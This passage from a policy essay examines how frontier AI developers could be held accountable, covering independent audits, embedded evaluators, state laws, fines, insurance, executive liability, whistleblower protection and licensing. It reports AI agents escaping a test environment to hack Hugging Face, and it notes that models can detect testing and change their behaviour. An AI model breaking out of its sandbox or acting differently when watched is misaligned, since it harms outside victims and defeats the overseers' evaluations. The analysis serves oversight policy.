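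Schellman sells such assessments, so Desai would benefit from rules that required accredited auditors. But her objection seems right, and anyone can check it against the published text. She also wants auditors to disclose what other business they do with the company and to say in the report what they did not examine. The companies could adopt both measures at little cost, without waiting for a law.

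### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with continuing access, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Unlike a periodic auditor, an evaluator with continuing access could see those changes as they happened.

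Some evidence already suggests that closer access helps. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that would have been very hard to find from outside. An evaluator who stayed on could also check whether OpenAI had fixed them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors permanently at every operating nuclear power plant, a practice that began in the late 1970s. It normally moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The leak had gone on for years while inspectors were stationed at the plant. Being on site gave them the opportunity to find the problem, but they still had to look in the right place and understand what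 they saw.

Nuclear inspectors also have advantages that voluntary evaluators lack. The government pays them, the plant can't send them away, and the commission can shut the plant down. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access, but that alone does not determine who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish, or whether a company must delay a model when they object.

Evaluators' dependence on companies for payment is easier to remove than their dependence on them for access. METR says it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations and relies on donations, though companies have given it free use of their models. Relying on donations removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still needs the companies to give it access. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has much the same incentive to soften it as an auditor that expects to lose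 a fee.

### State laws and certificates

Some American states have gone further than the White House. Illinois requires safety audits of AI developers under SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring. Companies can abandon the accord and their promises about embedded evaluators when these become inconvenient, as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause. A legal duty fixes that weakness, but it does not guarantee a good audit, as Gujarat's compulsory audits showed.

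California has concentrated on the auditors. Crowell & Moring reports that in autumn 2026 the state adopted laws creating a process for validating them. The two bills on the subject were AB 1405 and SB 813. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct. Such a register would help answer Desai's question about who is qualified.

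As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence if someone sued over harm that the model caused. Such a defence gives companies a strong reason both to seek certification and to look for the easiest certifier, especially if several compete for their business.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, make a commercial case for certificates. They argue that AI companies earn too little from being careful because customers cannot tell which companies are careful. Publishing more information doesn't solve this, since customers cannot verify it, and a company that describes its product's flaws helps its rivals and anyone who wants to sue it.

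Suppose customers would pay $10 for a service from a careful company and $4 for one from a careless company. Being careful costs a company $4. If customers can't tell the two apart and half of the companies are careful, they will pay either one about $7, so the careful company keeps $3 and the careless one $7. If there were a certificate that only the careful company could get, the careful company would keep $6 and the careless one $4.

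Investors, like customers, may find the risks of AI hard to assess. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a survey of 56 people in venture capital, in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

The argument for certificates works best when carelessness hurts the customer, for example through wrong medical advice, and works badly when it hurts somebody else. A business that buys an AI agent has little reason to pay extra to protect the computers of a company it has never heard of. Certificates are therefore a poor substitute for required audits when the harm falls on outsiders, as the most serious harms from AI probably would.

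Papakonstantinou and colleagues would also make certificates depend on both proven benefits and avoiding harm. That standard makes sense for a tool that helps doctors read scans, but it could be misleading for a frontier model, because a model that helps a million students may also help one person make a weapon.

None of the American arrangements clearly meets all five conditions:

| Arrangement | What it helps with | What its value still depends on |
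|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A board committee receives the auditor's findings | The company hires the auditor and decides what its controls should do, and nobody outside has to act |
| Embedded evaluators | Access, and keeping findings up to date | Who chooses them, what they may publish, and whether the company must respond |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers have a legal duty to undergo audits | How independent the auditors are, and what the state does with a bad report |
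| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Establishing which auditors are qualified | Whether developers have to use them, and who pays |

Combining these approaches could work better than using any one alone. A state could require the audit, assign an auditor from an approved list, pay the auditor from a levy on developers and have a second auditor repeat part of the work. Duflo and colleagues tested a similar system.

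### Too few auditors, too many secrets

Random assignment requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Very few organisations could examine a frontier AI company thoroughly, and many of the people with the right skills have worked for such a company or might like to. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, in either direction. This would protect independence but make the shortage worse. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they know the shortage well and might benefit from the proposed remedies.

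They also want a body to inspect the auditors, like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron. The board chooses some of each large accounting firm's audits and re-examines them. Its history shows why inspection plans need to stay secret. Staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and improved the files in advance. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams. Similarly, back-checks in Gujarat were useful partly because nobody knew when they would happen.

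AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret from auditors. A stolen copy of a model's weights could do great damage, and a spy could bribe or deceive anyone with access. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors at the company's offices, or using AI to summarise it for them. If they relied on summaries, the auditors would have to trust the AI that wrote them.

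One proposal sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they can justify. The lowest level matches the best current practice, and the proposal recommends the second for the leading companies in the near term. Only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An auditor can therefore reduce the public's dependence on a developer's honesty but cannot yet remove it, so a company's record of telling the truth still matters even when it has a good audit report.

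Auditors also need tests that work. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that the most capable models can increasingly detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to do this, but a model might learn to do it without anyone intending it. Plant operators in Gujarat knew the dates of the auditors' visits, so they too could run their pollution-control equipment on those days.

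The nearest equivalent of an unannounced visit may be a search through records of what models did in ordinary use, where there were fewer signs of a test. OpenAI's review of its models' past activity found incidents that affected more than 100 organisations. An outside auditor could repeat that search on a random sample of the records, but only if the company had kept them all and handed them over unedited.

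## Fines, lawsuits and personal responsibility

Fines and lawsuits can give a company a reason to act on a bad audit report. But a company that cares only about money will still break a rule whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty.

Suppose a company would gain $5 billion by hiding a fault in its product and has a 10% chance of being punished. A $20 billion penalty would cost the company only $2 billion on average, so hiding the fault would still be profitable. The penalty would have to exceed $50 billion to make honesty more profitable. Taking back the profit alone would achieve very little, because the company would still keep its $5 billion nine times out of ten.

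Regulators can also raise the chance of punishment. If that chance were one in three, any penalty above $15 billion would be enough. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2023 that about a third of frauds at large American companies are detected. They studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, because these companies were examined unusually closely after the auditor collapsed. An AI company that hides a failed safety test may be less likely to be caught, because fewer outsiders are looking.

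Delay weakens deterrence further. If the company can earn 7% a year on its $5 billion, a penalty that comes ten years later has to be about $98 billion to deter as much as $50 billion today.

This calculation assumes that companies know what they are risking. Citigroup did not expect to lose a fortune on its safest-looking securities, and OpenAI presumably did not expect its agents to attack Hugging Face. The threat of a penalty gives a company a reason to look for such dangers, but it does not ensure that the company estimates them accurately.

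### Meta's penalties and its profits

Meta earned about $60 billion in 2025 on revenue of roughly $200 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026).

| Penalty in 2026 | Amount | Share of 2025 profit | Time Meta takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety (both orders) | $942 million | 1.6% | Six days |
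| Multistate settlement | $17.1 billion | 29% | Three and a half months |
| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion | 42% | Five months |

Losing six days' profit is unlikely to change how a company designs its products, but larger sums do hurt earnings. Legal expenses of about $10 billion, tied to the multistate settlement, helped push Meta's third-quarter operating income down by 37%.

RTTNews' *Meta Hit With Record $25 Bln Fine Over Facebook Data Practices* (2026) reports that the violations in the privacy case ran from 2010 to 2021. Facebook's annual reports for those years show a total profit of about $145 billion, nearly six times the penalty. But Facebook might have earned most of that profit even if it had been honest about privacy. Nobody has worked out how much it gained from the deception, so we can't say whether $25 billion would have been enough to deter it.

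New Mexico's lawyers had argued that Meta would change its behavior only if the penalty affected its share price. Associated Press reported that the shares were trading 2% higher just after the order. The rise is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems, because Meta was due to announce its quarterly results later that day, investors knew that the state had asked for up to $40 billion, and many of them probably expected a cut on appeal. The company was worth nearly $2 trillion, according to Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026), so even an entirely unexpected bill for $25 billion should lower the price by only about 1.25%.

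The delay is harder to excuse. The order came 12 years after Kogan collected the data, and an appeal is still ahead. If Meta loses, interest of about $3.75 billion a year on the unpaid penalty will at least make further delay expensive. AI developers replace their best models several times a year, so a penalty that late would concern a product hardly anyone remembered, and the managers responsible might have left long before.

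### Checking as a substitute for fines

Customers can also punish a company by checking its product and leaving if they find it unsafe. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study this, with users and AI developers dealing with each other repeatedly. Developers choose between a safe product, which costs more to make, and an unsafe one, which exposes them to a penalty. Users choose whether to adopt the product and how often to pay for a check. In the model, trusting a developer means checking it less often.

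In one example, a developer earns 4 units each round that a user adopts its product. Making the product safe costs 0.5 units per round, and the penalty for an unsafe product is 0.1. Over ten rounds with a user who never checks, an unsafe developer earns 39 units and a safe one earns 35. A user who always checks leaves after the first unsafe round, so the unsafe developer earns only 3.9 units, while the safe one still earns 35. A developer with careful users therefore has far more to lose from their leaving than from the penalty.

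Checking also costs users money, so they check less once most developers are safe, and unsafe products become profitable again. In the simulations with this small penalty, developers settled on safe products when checks were cheap. When a check cost 0.5 units, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1 unit, developers turned to unsafe products and users stopped using AI.

If nobody checks, developers make their products safe only when the penalty for not doing so is greater than the cost of safety. When the penalty is smaller, users abandon an unsafe product if it harms them, but if they still benefit from it, everyone adopts it and it stays unsafe. The second outcome is more worrying for frontier AI, because a business whose AI agent works well has little reason to leave a developer whose tests led to a break-in on somebody else's computers.

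The model contains no data about real companies, so its results depend entirely on its assumptions. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that it treats all users as alike, represents the regulator only as a fixed penalty and ignores that outsiders see only some incidents. It also leaves out people who are neither users nor developers. In reality, no customer can check a secret training run at any price, so cheap checks depend on laws about access.

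### Who is liable for what an AI system does

Anyone harmed by a company can normally sue it, but since 1996 Section 230 has blocked many lawsuits over what users post online. In 1995 an anonymous user of the internet service AOL posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number as the contact. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL repeatedly. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that he could not hold AOL liable, even though AOL knew about the posts.

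New Mexico got past Section 230 by suing Meta over its own conduct, namely its assurances about privacy and the design of its platforms.

Section 230 probably doesn't protect chatbot developers, because it doesn't cover information that a company helped to create. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, said in 2023 that it did not cover generative AI. A developer might still claim protection when its chatbot only repeats text from a website.

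A company without this protection can still win in court. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost in 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and OpenAI warned users about errors. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, and a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead in May 2025. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether its chatbot was to blame.

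Section 230 hardly matters when an AI agent hacks a computer, because the harm doesn't come from something a user posted. The victim has to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when most of the evidence is inside the company. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when their own cybersecurity tests lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. If that meant liability without proof of carelessness, a victim like Hugging Face would only have to show where the attack came from.

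### Insurance and harms nobody could pay for

A company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its model could cause a disaster that costs $10 trillion. A safeguard that makes the disaster one percentage point less likely is worth $100 billion to the public, but only $10 billion to the shareholders, who can lose no more than $1 trillion. If the safeguard costs $20 billion, the company has no financial reason to buy it, even if it is certain it would be sued.

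Compulsory insurance helps with smaller disasters. It ensures that victims receive some money, and insurers will charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. But insurers set prices using records of past losses, and few exist for AI. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies.

The American nuclear industry has had compulsory insurance since 1957. Owners must buy about $500 million of cover for each plant, and after a serious accident at any plant, all reactor owners must contribute to a shared fund. The insurance and the fund would together provide about $16 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly $190 billion. The plant's owner could not pay, and the government had taken control of the company in 2012.

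The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this problem in 2024. When an AI system causes modest harm in an accident that could easily have been much worse, he would let courts add punitive damages to reflect the worse outcome. The Hugging Face attack might qualify. This would make a company pay for a dangerous practice while it still has the money. However, a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

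So for the worst harms, neither fines nor insurance can replace rules that apply before a model can do the damage.

### Managers who answer for their decisions

Shareholders pay a company's fines, so a fine may not trouble the manager who caused it. Zuckerberg is an exception because he owns about 14% of Meta and would bear roughly $3.5 billion of the $25 billion penalty. Most executives own far less of their companies.

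Since 2016, the UK's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to name the person responsible for each important part of the business, and regulators must approve that person. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many customers out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, its former chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that a supplier was ready. An AI company could similarly name one executive who must confirm that a test environment is sealed before agents run in it.

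There is little evidence that the British regime works. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England's regulatory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that. Regulators have punished few managers under it.

Better evidence comes from nineteenth-century New England, where bankers could be personally liable for their banks' debts and creditors could pursue property that a banker's wife had brought to the marriage. New laws then protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married afterwards. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found that banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Personal liability seems to make bankers more careful, at least when their family's wealth is at stake,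 which is a much larger threat than a fine of £81,620.

Companies can also reclaim pay. British banks must be able to recover bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. In 2017 Wells Fargo took back or cancelled about $75 million in pay to two former executives, after employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. Lilian Chan and colleagues found that American companies that voluntarily adopted such rules had to correct their financial statements less often. They later found that managers partly switched to other ways of improving their reported results, such as cutting research spending. An AI company that tied bonuses to the number of reported incidents could likewise expect fewer reports, even if it had just as many incidents.

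Florida is trying to hold an AI executive personally responsible under existing law. Its lawsuit names Sam Altman as a defendant alongside OpenAI and alleges that they concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. Personal penalties could lead managers to avoid asking questions whose answers might incriminate them, so a good rule would punish executives for failing to find out about serious risks as well as for failing to act on them.

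### Whistleblowers

Employees often provide the evidence of what managers knew, as Frances Haugen did at Facebook. AI companies have sometimes made this difficult. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It abandoned the practice in May 2024, after journalists reported it.

California's SB 53 now bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The protection covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower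 law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of every danger. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. In a 2010 study of corporate fraud, Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of cases in health care, where a federal law often lets whistleblowers share in the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. An AI researcher may give up shares worth millions by speaking out, so legal protection alone may not be enough.

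### The penalties available now

Governments already have several ways to punish AI developers, though most had produced no result by early December 2026.

| Law | Main penalties | Use against frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | For developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; the European Commission can also restrict or recall a model | The Commission gained these powers in August 2026; no fine is publicly known |
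| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | No penalty is publicly known |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Orders to change conduct, with fines mainly for breaking an order or rule | Investigation and subpoenas |
| State consumer and nuisance laws | Fines, court orders and repayment of profits | Lawsuits against OpenAI by Florida, California and eight other states |

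The European fine is large enough to matter. For a company of Meta's size, 3% of revenue is $6 billion, a tenth of annual profit. But the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 equals only about nine minutes of Meta's profit.

SB 53 is also narrow, because it sets no safety standard. It punishes large developers that fail to publish required documents, lie about their compliance or fail to report serious incidents. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied, a defence often available to companies that write their own rules.

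After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety laws. It wanted them to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could bypass another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed a stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer and confirmed it on September 30 (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*), without saying whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, and The News International reports that the agency also intends to question senior executives under oath. The FTC usually cannot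 fine a company for a first deceptive act. It could fine Facebook $5 billion in 2019 because the company was already under a 2012 order.

State attorneys general have moved faster by using older laws. On October 14, eight of them filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). OpenAI said it had added protections for young people and would keep improving them (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

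California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on November 16, only four months after it happened. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. The state wants a court to order secure testing and monitoring and to impose fines of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it is suing over.

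As in New Mexico, the size of any fine will depend on how the court counts violations. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If each incident counted as one violation, the fine would total $200,000. A fine that small would be pointless, so the court orders matter more. OpenAI complains that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That is a weak defence against the charge of carelessness, but a judge may hesitate to slow one company while its rivals carry on.

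### Permission before release

A licensing system, like those for new medicines and nuclear plants, puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that its product is safe enough before it may proceed. If nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, a licensing authority can refuse to approve it, while a state that relies on punishment must wait until the model causes harm.

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability with rules set in advance. Liability works well when the company understands the risk better than the regulator does, because the company can then choose the cheapest precaution. Rules work better when the company could not pay for the harm or might never be sued. All of these conditions apply to frontier AI, which suggests using liability for ordinary harms, such as bad advice or a minor data leak, and requiring permission only for abilities that could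 cause a catastrophe.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposes a coordinated slowdown and points to developers' enormous liability if their models do damage, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* in Tom's Hardware. His argument is reasonable for damage that a developer can afford to pay for. But he also said that laboratories should shut down if their experiments are unsafe, which requires somebody to judge their safety before the damage happens.

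Some states are asking courts to do this. Florida has requested a temporary order to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it. The eight states' demands include a restriction on models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). A judge would struggle to enforce that because there is no agreed test for alignment. Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor for Meta because the measures were unclear, and human values are harder to measure than teenagers' screen time. A bipartisan coalition of attorneys general has also asked Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

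A licensing authority would face the same shortage of tests, but it could employ specialists, set narrower conditions and revise them as the science improved. For example, it could require a developer to show that a team of skilled attackers could not get an agent out of its test environment after a month of trying. A deadline for its decisions would reduce the delays that David Sacks warned about.

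Companies would also need permission to train or test models above a certain level of ability, even models they never planned to sell, so that the rules covered accidents during testing, like the Hugging Face attack. The authority would need penalties for companies that went ahead without permission. But it could suspend the licence of a company that broke the conditions, and that threat works even against a company that could never pay for the harm.
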